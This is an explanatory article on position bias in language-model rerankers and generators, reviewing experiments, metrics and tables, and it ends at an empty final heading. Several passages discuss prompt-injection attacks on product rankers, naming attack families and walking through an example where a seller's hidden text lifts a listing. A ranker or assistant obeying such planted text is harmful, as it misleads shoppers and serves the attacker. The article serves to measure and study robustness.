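# Position bias in language-model rerankers and generators, and its effect on robustness tests

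## What are rerankers and generators, and what is position bias?

A large language model, a program trained to continue text, takes its input as one sequence, so anyone who gives it several documents has to put them in some order. Position bias is a change in the model's output caused by that order alone. For example, moving one document can change the answer even though the question and the set of documents stay the same.

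Search systems use language models in two roles where position bias matters. A reranker sorts documents that a search engine has already found. A generator writes an answer or a recommendation from the documents in its prompt, the text that the model receives. The bias is a nuisance for ordinary users and a bigger problem for anyone who measures robustness. A tester who wants to know whether planted text can manipulate such a system has to put the planted document somewhere, and part of the result will be due to its position.

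### One query, three stages

Suppose a shopper types "waterproof hiking boots" into a shop's assistant. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for such queries on Amazon product listings, with numbers small enough to follow by hand.

The retriever first scores every product in the collection against the query, so it has to use little compute per product. Yin and colleagues ran two retrievers separately. One was BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, and the other was a dense retriever, which converts the query and documents into vectors and compares them. The ten best products go to the reranker, the language model Qwen3-8B, which takes all ten listings together and returns them in a new order. The first five then go into the prompt of the generator, also Qwen3-8B, which recommends three. Answering from retrieved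 documents is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Only the top five boots after reranking enter the generator's prompt, so the boot in sixth place is left out, however well it would have done there.

Each stage also sets the positions for the next. A document's place in the retriever's ranking becomes its slot in the reranker's input, where slot 1 comes first, and its place after reranking becomes its slot in the generator's prompt. The same boots may be in slot 9 for the reranker and slot 2 for the generator. Position bias can therefore arise at both stages, and the two biases can work in opposite directions, as they did in a swap test by Yin and colleagues.

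### Pairs, sets, lists and windows

The simplest way to rank documents with a language model is pointwise ranking, which scores each document alone. Because the prompt contains no other documents, position among them can't bias the score. But this method often needs the model's internal probabilities, and Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* that proprietary models may not expose them.

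In the other formats, the model compares documents. In pairwise ranking, it is given two documents and picks the more relevant one. *AcuRank* (2025) gives the number of calls as n² for n documents, or 10,000 for a hundred candidates. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best document from a small set, and a sorting algorithm such as heapsort or bubblesort selects the next set and assembles the ranking from the winners. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) presents this format, introduced by Zhuang and colleagues, as a way to reduce calls without running into the length limits of longer lists. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the top ten of a hundred passages, three passages at a time, took about 123 calls per query with heapsort and 448 with bubblesort.

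In listwise ranking, the model orders all the passages it is given at once. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), each passage has a number, and the model writes out the numbers from most to least relevant. A hundred passages did not fit into ChatGPT's input at the time, so the model ordered one part of the list at a time, using a sliding window. With eight passages, a window of four and a step of two, the model first orders places 5 to 8. The window then moves up two places, so the model compares the top two passages from the first call, now in places 5 and 6, with the passages in places 3 and 4. In the last call, it orders places 1 to 4. The benchmark runs used a hundred passages with a window of twenty and a step of ten, which takes nine calls.

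A passage can move up into the next window only through the overlap. A relevant passage that starts in place 95 has to finish in the top ten of eight windows in a row before the ninth can put it near the top of the list. Each time it moves up, it enters the new window in slots 11 to 20, so a model that gives late slots too little weight would repeatedly hold it back. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) found many relevant passages "trapped" in their local block. Its plots don't show whether slot position contributed or the window schedule alone was the cause. They do show a listwise reranker drawing its top results from a wider range of starting places than a pointwise one, so the trapping is far from complete.

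One pass of the window puts only the top of the list in its final order. *RankLLM* (2025) gives the number of passes needed for a complete sort as the length of the list divided by the difference between the window size and the step size, which is ten passes for a hundred passages at the settings above. With a window of two and a step of one, the procedure is bubble sort.

Newer models can take the full list in one call. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) reports that ranking the full list at once is more efficient than using sliding windows and, after fine-tuning, also more accurate. However, larger inputs help only up to a point. When Li and colleagues widened the setwise window from three passages to twenty, the number of calls fell from 452 to 49 with almost no loss of quality, but quality dropped sharply at fifty and a hundred passages. Putting more documents in one call also creates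 more positions, so their order can matter more.

### What an unbiased model would do

Write q for the query, D for the set of documents and π for any way of ordering them. A model f is free of position bias if

f(q, π(D)) = f(q, D) for every π.

The candidates given to a reranker form a set, so the order in which they are listed should not affect the result. Bito, Ren and He (2026) state this requirement for recommenders in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, where they say the ranking should depend on the user and on what the candidates contain. Their earlier paper, *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), applies the requirement to scores, so that each item must keep its own score under any reordering of the list. In a standard decoder, which processes text from left to right, an item's score depends on the user's history and the item itself, but also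 on the items before it and its position in the list, which should not affect it.

For generators, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser condition than the equation above, requiring only that average accuracy over a dataset be about the same under any two orderings. It measures the bias as accuracy at the best position minus accuracy at the worst. This gap can be small even when many individual answers depend on the order. For example, if moving the key document turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, average accuracy stays the same, although the output has changed for twenty questions.

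Ten documents can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, too many to test, so researchers usually move one document and hold the rest fixed. *Ranked by Position* (2026) did this with a film recommender, placing the same irrelevant candidate in every input position. The candidate's average output rank varied by 3.09 places in a standard reranker and by 0.06 in one built to ignore order.

Another common check measures exposure, or how often each input slot supplies a top-k item. If K candidates come in random order and the model has no position bias, each slot should do so with probability k/K, or 20% for the top five of 25. A model that ranked at random would also pass this check, and Bito and colleagues, who use the baseline, warn against relying on it.

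A model may answer differently on a second run even when nothing has moved, so a changed answer is not always a sign of position bias. In their whole-pool experiments, Li and colleagues repeated identical runs five times and got the same scores to four decimal places. Reversing or shuffling the candidates lowered the scores of all three models tested, so randomness is unlikely to explain the drop.

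In a real pipeline, the input order is the retriever's ranking, which carries information. A model that favours early slots uses that information, which may well improve its results when the retriever is good. This preference still counts as bias by the definition, and for robustness it should, because the model gives the same advantage to any passage placed in those slots. But a drop in quality after shuffling combines the harm from the bias with the loss of useful ranking information.

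### Slots and locations inside a document

Papers use "position" to mean either a whole document's place in the list, called its slot, or the location of a piece of text inside one document, such as the beginning or end. The pipeline study by Yin and colleagues compares documents in slots 6 and 10. The ranker study by Yin and colleagues also has a heading on position sensitivity, but it covers text planted at the front or back of a passage. That study follows a design by Qian and colleagues that presents each pair in both orders and shuffles the larger sets, so its front-and-back results don't measure the effect of slots.

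A sentence's position within its document and the document's slot are not independent in the model's input. The end of the document in slot 1 is right next to the beginning of the document in slot 2, and the end of the last document may be the last thing before the model's answer. The two positions still need separate tests, because whoever controls a web page can choose where on the page a sentence goes but has much less influence over the page's slot.

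A model shows primacy when it gives extra weight to the earliest part of its input, and recency when it gives extra weight to the latest part. When it does both, it gives less weight to the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

A passage in a favoured position may be useless or even hostile. A distractor is a passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer. For example, if the question asks when a bridge opened, a passage about its designer that gives no date is a distractor. Distractors can occur without anyone intending harm, whereas hostile text is put into a document to manipulate the model. Yin and colleagues sort attacks on recommenders into three families by the access they need. Instruction overrides are fixed texts and need no access to the model. In the second family, another language model refines the text using the target system's outputs. Gradient-based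 attacks need the target model's weights.

### Attack success rate and nDCG@10

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which hostile text achieves its stated aim. Interpreting it requires checking both what counts as a success and which cases are included in the total.

The attack's aim differs between studies. In the ranker study, an attack succeeds if the model picks the planted document as the best or puts it at the top of the list. In the pipeline study, it succeeds if the product's title appears among the generator's three recommendations. That study also tracks whether the document survived retrieval and whether it reached one of the generator's five slots.

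The denominator of the success rate also varies. Yin and colleagues divide by the number of cases with a valid output. For one attack on Llama-3.3-70B in listwise ranking, they count 1,595 successes among 2,919 valid outputs, or 54.6%. Over all 4,096 cases in the run, the rate would be 38.9%. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures how the model behaved when it produced a usable ranking.

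nDCG@10 measures something else, the quality of the top ten results. Each document has a gain according to its relevance, and the score divides the gain by a number that grows with the rank:

DCG@10 = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + … + g₁₀/log₂11

where g₁ is the gain of the document in first place, and so on. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. (*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* multiplies it by a hundred, so its 75.59 would be 0.756 elsewhere.)

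The Amazon data have human labels, with a gain of 1 for an exact match, 0.1 for a substitute, 0.01 for a complement and 0 for an irrelevant product. For one exact match, one substitute and one irrelevant product, the best order gives a sum of 1 + 0.1/1.585 + 0 = 1.063. If the substitute comes first and the exact match second, the sum is 0.1 + 1/1.585 = 0.731, and nDCG is 0.731/1.063 = 0.688. Swapping the lower two products instead, with the exact match still first, only lowers nDCG to 1.05/1.063 = 0.988.

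A high attack success rate therefore doesn't always come with a large drop in nDCG@10. An attack that moves one irrelevant product above another counts as a success but doesn't change nDCG@10. Yin and colleagues report both measures for this reason.

### Three documents, six orders

In an invented example for the boots query, listing A is a waterproof hiking boot (an exact match), B is a trail shoe (a substitute), and C is a tent. Based on content alone, a reranker would score them 0.70, 0.66 and 0.40. Suppose it also adds a bonus that depends on each listing's slot: 0.10 for slot 1, nothing for slot 2, and 0.05 for slot 3.

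| Input order | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 | A |
| A, C, B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.40 | A |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.45 | B |
| B, C, A | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.40 | B |
| C, A, B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.50 | B |
| C, B, A | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 | A |

Moving the boot (A) from the front to the back of the list A, B, C changes the order to B, C, A. The trail shoe then wins, and nDCG falls from 1 to 0.688. Part of this effect comes from B moving up to slot 1. If A and C swap places instead, B stays in slot 2 and the boot still wins.

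Suppose the seller of the trail shoe, B, adds hostile text that raises B's score by 0.10. In both the order A, B, C and the order C, B, A, B is in slot 2 and scores 0.76. The attack fails in the first order, where the highest competing score is 0.80, but succeeds in the second, where it is 0.75.

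## How does a passage's position change what a generator does with it?

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues ran the test that gave the effect its name. They gave a language model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the rest were the distractors that a retriever ranked as most relevant to the question. They moved the answer passage to different positions in the list, kept the distractors in order of relevance, and counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

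As reference points, they also measured accuracy when the model got no documents and had to answer from memory, and when it got only the answer passage. The table gives accuracy in percent for lists of twenty passages, with the reference points in the outer columns.

| Model | No documents | Slot 1 | Slot 5 | Slot 10 | Slot 15 | Slot 20 | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
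| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

With twenty passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points lower when the answer passage was in slot 10 than when it was in slot 1. In slots 10 and 15, it did slightly worse than with no documents. It also fell below its no-document score with 30 passages. With ten passages it beat that score in every slot, as the other models did with any number of passages.

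In the no-document column, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56% of the questions correctly from memory, and it can answer those questions correctly wherever the passage is. The 22-point gap therefore probably understates how much the model's use of a passage depended on its position.

For two of the models, adding distractors lowered the score more than moving the answer passage did. MPT-30B-Instruct scored 81.9% with the answer passage alone and 56.3% with the same passage in its best slot among twenty, a drop of 25.6 points. The choice of slot made a difference of only 4.5 points. For Claude-1.3, the drop from adding distractors was 16.0 points and the difference between slots was 4.2.

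Liu and colleagues tested whether the models relied on the top of the list because they had learned in training that search results come best first. They shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell a little at the front and rose a little in the middle and at the end, but the curve kept its U shape. Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors made the task easier for every model, but position still affected accuracy. They ran GPT-4 on only 500 questions because the full experiments would have cost more than $6,000. It was more accurate than the other models but had the same U-shaped curve.

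### Finding a string and answering a question

A model can fail this test because it doesn't find the right passage, or because it finds the passage but doesn't use it well. To test finding on its own, Liu and colleagues removed natural language from the task. They gave the model a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs of random strings and asked it to return the value for one key.

Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every list length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the key-value pair was in the middle. LongChat had trouble when the pair was at the start of the 140-pair list because it tended to write code for looking up the key instead of giving the value, so a low score in one position doesn't always mean that the model failed to find something there.

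Claude-1.3 could copy a string from anywhere in a list of 140 key-value pairs, or about 7,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads). But it answered at most 60.1% of the questions correctly from twenty passages, or about 3,000 tokens. Its wrong answers therefore weren't due to trouble finding exact matches.

The same fix also affected the two tasks differently. When Liu and colleagues put the key before the list as well as after it, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) scored 100% with 300 pairs, up from 45.6% at its worst position. In question answering, putting the question before the documents as well as after them hardly changed how accuracy varied with position.

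### Not every curve is a U

To tell the shapes apart, *Mixing Matters* (2026) measures primacy and recency separately:

primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

With slot 10 as the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a primacy of 22.0 points and a recency of 9.4 in the twenty-passage results above, so its curve is a lopsided U. Claude-1.3 has a shallow, nearly symmetrical U, with a primacy of 3.1 and a recency of 3.3. MPT-30B-Instruct has 1.5 and 4.1, so most of its effect is at the end. "Lost in the middle" describes LongChat poorly, because its accuracy drops after the first slot and doesn't really recover, giving it a primacy of 13.3 and a recency of −0.3.

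Effects of two or three points are hard to measure. *Mixing Matters* reuses Liu's ten-document data and builds ten prompts for each question, one with the answer document in each slot, keeping the distractors and length the same. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, with each question's ten prompts kept together. In a check on 200 questions, shuffling the distractors alone changed mean accuracy by up to 2.3 points. That is more than MPT-30B-Instruct's primacy effect, but the check used other models, so it is only a rough guide.

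The shape of the curve can change with model size, even within one family. When Liu and colleagues ran the twenty-passage test on Llama-2, the models with 7 billion parameters showed only recency bias, while those with 13 and 70 billion showed the U shape. Further training on instructions and human feedback cut the gap between the best and worst positions from about 20 points to 10 for the 13-billion model, but made little difference at 70 billion. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trace the two ends of the curve to different retrieval demands in the training data, which would be consistent with this variation.

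### Longer inputs

A longer list of passages lowers accuracy much more in some positions than in others. When the list grew from ten passages to thirty, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K)'s accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.4% in the first position and rose slightly, from 62.5% to 63.7%, in the last. The largest drop was in the middle, where the lowest score fell from 61.0% to 50.5%. A test of only one position could therefore find either little harm from tripling the input or a loss of about ten points, depending on the position chosen.

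Position also seems to matter more when the input is longer than those a model saw in training. The accuracy of Flan-UL2, an older design that reads the input in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input fitted within its training length of 2,048 tokens. On longer inputs, its accuracy began to drop when the relevant passage was in the middle.

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the test to much longer inputs in *HELMET*, a benchmark that covers 59 models and input lengths from 8K to 128K tokens, where K is 1,024. For three question-answering datasets, they filled the input with retrieved distractors and placed the answer passage at six evenly spaced depths. They did the same with a key-value lookup.

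The results mostly showed a slope instead of a U, with models generally doing best on text near the end of the input and having trouble with facts in the middle and earlier parts. Some models, such as Llama-3 and Llama-3.2, still tended to favour the beginning. But on long inputs, models often did better with facts in the middle than at the start, the opposite of what the 2023 curves would predict. A developer who relied on those curves and put the most important passage first could have chosen one of the worst positions for it.

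HELMET's overall scores average over positions, so they mostly show the effect of length. On its question-answering tasks with retrieved passages, Llama-3.1-70B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored almost the same at 8K tokens, 74.0 and 73.9. At 128K, GPT-4o scored 70.2 and Llama scored 56.2. Longer inputs in this design also contain more distractors, so the drop isn't purely an effect of length.

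*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes earlier work that could reconcile the two shapes, a U at 3,000 tokens and a slope at 128K. In that work, primacy peaked when the relevant content was in the first half of the context window (the maximum input a model accepts), while recency dominated longer inputs. But for at least one model, how full the window was made almost no difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo came in versions with 4K and 16K windows, and Liu's twenty passages filled about 72% of the first and 18% of the second, yet the two versions' curves were nearly identical.

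### Questions that need several passages

So far, each question needed only one passage, but many real questions need more. Researchers call these multi-hop questions. For example, to name the country where a bridge's designer was born, a model may need one passage that names the designer and another that gives the birthplace.

Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested them with two, three or four needed passages among twenty. Two passages can go into twenty slots in 190 ways and four passages in 4,845, so they picked eight or nine placements for each kind of question. The needed passages were adjacent in five of these placements and separated by distractors in the rest. The table gives GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in percent on questions with two needed passages, from three datasets.

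| Slots of the needed passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76.7 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| 10 and 11 | 71.4 | 58.0 | 41.2 |
| 15 and 16 | 72.8 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| 19 and 20 | 73.9 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| 10 and 15 | 70.2 | 56.4 | 38.2 |

Scores in the first four rows form a U for every dataset, but its depth varies widely. Moving the pair from the front to slots 10 and 11 lowered the score by 5 points on HotpotQA and 15 on MuSiQue.

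The last row shows that the distance between the passages can also matter. Moving a pair from slots 1 and 2 to slots 1 and 5 separates the passages, but it also moves one of them away from the front. Slots 10 and 15 allow a cleaner comparison because the table also has an adjacent pair near each. The separated pair did worse than both adjacent pairs on all three datasets, by 3.0 and 5.7 points on MuSiQue. The other instruction-tuned model, MPT-7B, lost 5 to 8 points in the same comparison on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, its separated pair scored between the two adjacent ones, so distance does not always matter.

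Position did not reliably matter more when questions required more reasoning steps. Its effect depended more on the dataset than on the number of passages needed. On questions that need four passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 88.7% and 91.3% across all nine placements in 2WikiMultihopQA, but between 41.9% and 59.6% in MuSiQue.

The third model was a version of Llama-2 7B that its developers had adapted for long inputs but not trained to follow instructions. It showed almost pure primacy. On two-passage questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 27.3% with the evidence in slots 1 and 2, 5.0% in slots 5 and 6, and 2.5% in the last two. Liu and colleagues had found only recency in Llama-2 7B. The tasks differ, but a model's position bias may change with further training.

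Baker and colleagues also tried two remedies. One, chain-of-thought prompting, asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. On two-passage MuSiQue questions, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at slots 10 and 11 from 41.2% to 44.3%. Accuracy at the front also rose, so the gap narrowed only from 15.0 points to 14.2.

The other was to replace each passage with a short summary, which made accuracy vary less with position, but by lowering it. Among the adjacent placements, the best score with summaries (41.1%) was slightly below the worst score with full passages (41.2%), presumably because the summaries had lost information that the questions needed. A small gap between positions is therefore not a sign of a good system unless accuracy is also high.

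### Models from 2025 and 2026

The position effect has largely disappeared for simple lookup. The usual test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks the model to find it. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites an early test in which Claude 2.1 found only 27% of needles and did markedly better near the top and bottom of the prompt. It also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 finds every needle, anywhere in a million tokens. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found a similar result for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered simple factual questions with high accuracy wherever the document was in the input, even when the input nearly reached the model's limit.

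These results don't carry over to harder tasks. In HELMET, Llama-3.1-8B had a perfect needle score at every length up to 128K tokens. Over the same range, its score fell from 70.8 to 59.5 for answering from retrieved passages and from 36.3 to 2.9 for answers with citations. Yen and colleagues compared how 35 models ranked on synthetic and realistic tasks, and no synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic ones. A needle usually stands out from the text around it, whereas a retrieved distractor is on the same subject as the answer.

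The best recent evidence for question answering comes from the 2026 study of generators by Li and colleagues. They repeated Liu's twenty-document design on eight models, with 500 questions in each language and the answer document in slot 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst slots was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, and between 2.1 and 2.8 for the six larger models, which included DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the curves were still U-shaped, but very shallow.

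The effect of position was 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, but some of this improvement may come from differences between the tests. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on another dataset and drew their distractors at random, which Liu and colleagues had found to make the task easier. A direct comparison would require testing GPT-5.2 on the original questions with the original distractors.

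The remaining gaps may also be partly noise. In a set of 500 questions, 2.1 points is ten or eleven questions. The best score minus the worst can never be negative, so even a model with no position bias would usually show some gap across five slots.

The results are less consistent outside English. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 had gaps of 6.3 and 6.2 points, while GPT-5.2 had a gap of 1.2. The Arabic gap also didn't consistently shrink with model size. It was 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

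Li and colleagues also tested "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and concluded that they are nearly immune to position bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 did have flatter curves in this mode, but two models from one developer are a narrow basis for such a general claim. To explain the result, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of them and had missed the most relevant document in 27.7%. But the researchers chose these questions by the number of correct answers across all five slots, so the analysis is better evidence of why thinking raised accuracy than of why it flattened the curve.

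All of these tests on newer models put the answer in a single passage. Baker and colleagues left newer and larger models to future work, so the evidence for a position effect on multi-hop questions still comes from models of the GPT-3.5 generation. The effect may have shrunk on these questions too, especially in models that reason at length, but single-passage results can't establish that.

The position effect is easier to find in recent models when the items are answer options instead of documents. Li and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, keeping the correct answer under the same letter throughout each run. Accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first, which is a primacy effect and not a U-shaped one. When DeepSeek-V4 answered directly, its accuracy varied by 8.1 points depending on the letter, compared with 2.7 points across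 slots in the English document test. Asking it to think step by step reduced the variation across letters to 1.5 points.

The rest of the prompt also affected the gap. Adding five worked examples raised it from 15.3 points to 56.9 for Qwen3-1.7B, perhaps because the correct answer letters in the examples were unevenly distributed. Even with step-by-step prompting, some gaps remained large in languages other than English. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, nearly as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap with documents in 2023.

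## How much does input order change a reranker's output?

The standard test of order dependence runs a reranker three times on the same query and passages, with the passages in the retriever's order, the reverse of that order, and a random order. Only the order differs between runs, so it is the cause of any change in nDCG@10 larger than run-to-run noise.

*ResRank* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a reranker that compresses each passage into a single vector and reads a hundred vectors in one call. The test used eight datasets from BEIR, a benchmark of search tasks on subjects such as medicine and news, and two sets of web-search queries. The table gives nDCG@10 for the BEIR average, three of the BEIR datasets and the 2019 web queries (DL19). The top row shows BM25's own ranking.

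| Input order | BEIR average | TREC-COVID | Touché | Signal | DL19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, no reranking | 0.438 | 0.595 | 0.442 | 0.331 | 0.506 |
| Retrieved | 0.544 | 0.841 | 0.395 | 0.353 | 0.736 |
| Random | 0.516 | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.277 | 0.699 |
| Reversed | 0.482 | 0.826 | 0.265 | 0.232 | 0.682 |

Reversing BM25's candidate order lowered ResRank's average score on BEIR by 6.2 points, where a point is 0.01 nDCG@10. With the original order, ResRank had improved on BM25 by 10.6 points, so the reversal removed nearly three-fifths of the benefit of reranking. On Signal, a dataset of tweets and news, ResRank with the reversed list scored 9.9 points below BM25 alone. On TREC-COVID, ResRank scored highest with the candidates in random order, but the dataset has only 50 queries, so the gain of 2.9 points could be chance.

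Some other systems depend much less on order. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) reports that shuffling fifty candidates lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, with the largest drop in recall at the top three. *Glance* (2026), in which a generator scores its own passages, tested BM25's order and four random orders on 100 queries. nDCG@10 stayed between 0.678 and 0.693 and was lowest with BM25's order. The median change in a passage's score was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.36, and a random order changed which passage ranked first in 9% of cases.

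### Does the retriever's order solve the problem?

Ke and colleagues reply that the problem is smaller in practice because retrievers already put the more relevant passages first. This is a reasonable argument, since nobody would deploy a reranker on a reversed list, so a ResRank user would not normally lose 6.2 points.

But the reply is weakest for the queries that most need a reranker. If the retriever ranks the best passage 80th, the model receives it in a position it undervalues, so the retriever's mistake is harder to correct. An average over all queries can hide this because it includes the many queries on which the retriever did well.

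Some systems have no relevance order to rely on. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives news feeds and federated search as examples. In news feeds, articles arrive by date, and federated search merges results from several sources without a common score.

Presenting candidates in the retriever's order doesn't always produce the best ranking. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, which had not been trained for ranking, grade a hundred candidates, twenty per prompt, and then sorted all hundred by grade. Averaged over 18 collections, nDCG@10 was 0.415 with the candidates in random order, 0.370 in the retriever's order and 0.347 in the reverse of the retriever's order.

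Frohmann and colleagues attribute the poor result for the retriever's order to which passages share a prompt. In that order, one prompt holds the twenty strongest candidates and another the twenty weakest. The model grades passages from 0 to 3, and a 2 among strong candidates means something different from a 2 among weak ones, so sorting all hundred together mixes different scales. When they assigned candidates to prompts in rotation, so that every prompt got some from each part of the list, the score rose to 0.422.

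An order test that splits the candidates into several prompts changes both each passage's position and which other passages share its prompt. ResRank processed all the candidates together, so each passage was ranked against the same others in every order.

### Twenty orders for each query

nDCG@10 can stay level while the ranking itself changes a lot. Bito and colleagues measured these changes directly in their study of preference consistency. They tested three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on recommending films from MovieLens and books from Amazon. For each user, a conventional recommender supplied 15, 25 or 50 candidates, and the language model ranked them in 20 random orders. The researchers read each ranking from the probabilities that the model gave to the candidates' labels. This involves no random sampling, so differences between the 20 rankings came from the input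 order.

Their consistency measures are based on q(i, j), the share of the 20 rankings that put candidate i above candidate j. A value of 0 or 1 means the input order never changed which candidate ranked higher, and 0.5 means each ranked higher in half of the rankings.

**Pairwise instability (PPI)** measures how far the preference depends on where the two candidates stand. Bito and colleagues divide the input into regions, such as head, middle and tail, and calculate q(i, j) separately for each combination of regions:

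PPI(i, j) = max q(i, j | bᵢ, bⱼ) − min q(i, j | bᵢ, bⱼ)

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the regions of the two candidates. Suppose film A always beats film B when A is in the tail and B in the head, but wins only 40% of the time when they trade places. The PPI of the pair is then at least 0.6. The overall score is the average over all pairs.

**Global inconsistency (GPI)** measures how much the 20 rankings disagree with a single fixed ranking. If the fixed ranking puts A above B and 14 of the 20 rankings agree, the pair contributes 6/20, or 0.3, for the six that disagree. GPI is the average contribution over all pairs, using the fixed ranking with the lowest average that a search by repeated swaps can find.

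**Output agreement** is the average of Kendall's τ over every two of the 20 rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −1.

**Exposure by slot** is the measure with the k/K baseline described earlier:

Eₖ(p) = P(candidate is in the top k | it started in slot p)

With lists of 25 items and no correction, average τ ranged from 0.58 for Qwen on films to 0.70 for Llama on books. A list of 25 contains 300 pairs, so changing the input order reversed 45 to 63 pairs in the output on average.

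Whether this counts as poor agreement depends on how the ranking is used. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* reports a τ of 0.638 over five random input orders, in the middle of Bito's range, and calls it high agreement. Kendall's τ weights a swap between places 24 and 25 the same as a swap between places 1 and 2, so the same value can occur when the top results are stable and the lower ones are disordered, or when the top results themselves are unstable.

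The uncorrected PPI scores, from 0.39 to 0.54, probably overstate the instability. Three regions give nine combinations, so 20 orders provide only about two observations for each. The difference between the maximum and minimum tends to be large with samples this small. The scores are still useful for comparing methods because all the methods had the same number of orders.

GPI was between 0.10 and 0.14, so one fixed ranking would contradict only 10 to 14% of the preferences. This suggests that the models' preferences followed a fairly coherent order despite the reversals.

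PPI, GPI and τ rank the correction methods in the same order for every model and dataset, but this isn't independent confirmation because all three are calculated from the same 20 rankings. τ can be calculated from q(i, j) alone, since the share of reversed pairs for M rankings is the average of 2q(1 − q) × M/(M − 1).

### Flat exposure with inconsistent rankings

Bito and colleagues also tested three corrections. One combines three runs on shuffled lists. Another picks the top item, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats. The third, adapted from a method called STELLA, uses calibration lists to estimate how the slot of the right item relates to the slot of the model's top choice. For a new list, it runs the model on up to ten orders and updates each candidate's probability according to the slot of the top choice.

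The table gives the results for Llama on films, with lists of 25. The hit rate is the share of cases in which an item the user chose was in the top five.

| Method | Model runs per list | Hit rate | PPI | GPI | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 |
| Three combined runs | 3 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 |
| One pick at a time | 25 | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 |
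| Adapted STELLA | up to 10 | 0.592 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 |

Without a correction, items in early slots reached the top five less often than items in late slots. STELLA made exposure flatter, but its rankings of the same list barely agreed across input orders, with τ below 0.13 for every model and dataset. Its GPI of 0.365 was also close to the value for random rankings, which is at least about 0.41 with 20 orders.

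Exposure can be flat in this case because it counts how often each slot supplies a top item and ignores which item it was. Suppose a model ranks the same five films in five different input orders. If a different film wins each time and each slot supplies the winner once, exposure is even although the recommendation keeps changing.

STELLA also had the best hit rate for all three models on both datasets. A possible explanation is that it learns only from the model's top choice in each run, so it may find one good item and leave the rest in nearly arbitrary order. In that case, the low τ would exaggerate the changes a user sees. Measuring agreement for the top five alone would settle this.

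### When a changed ranking changes the answer

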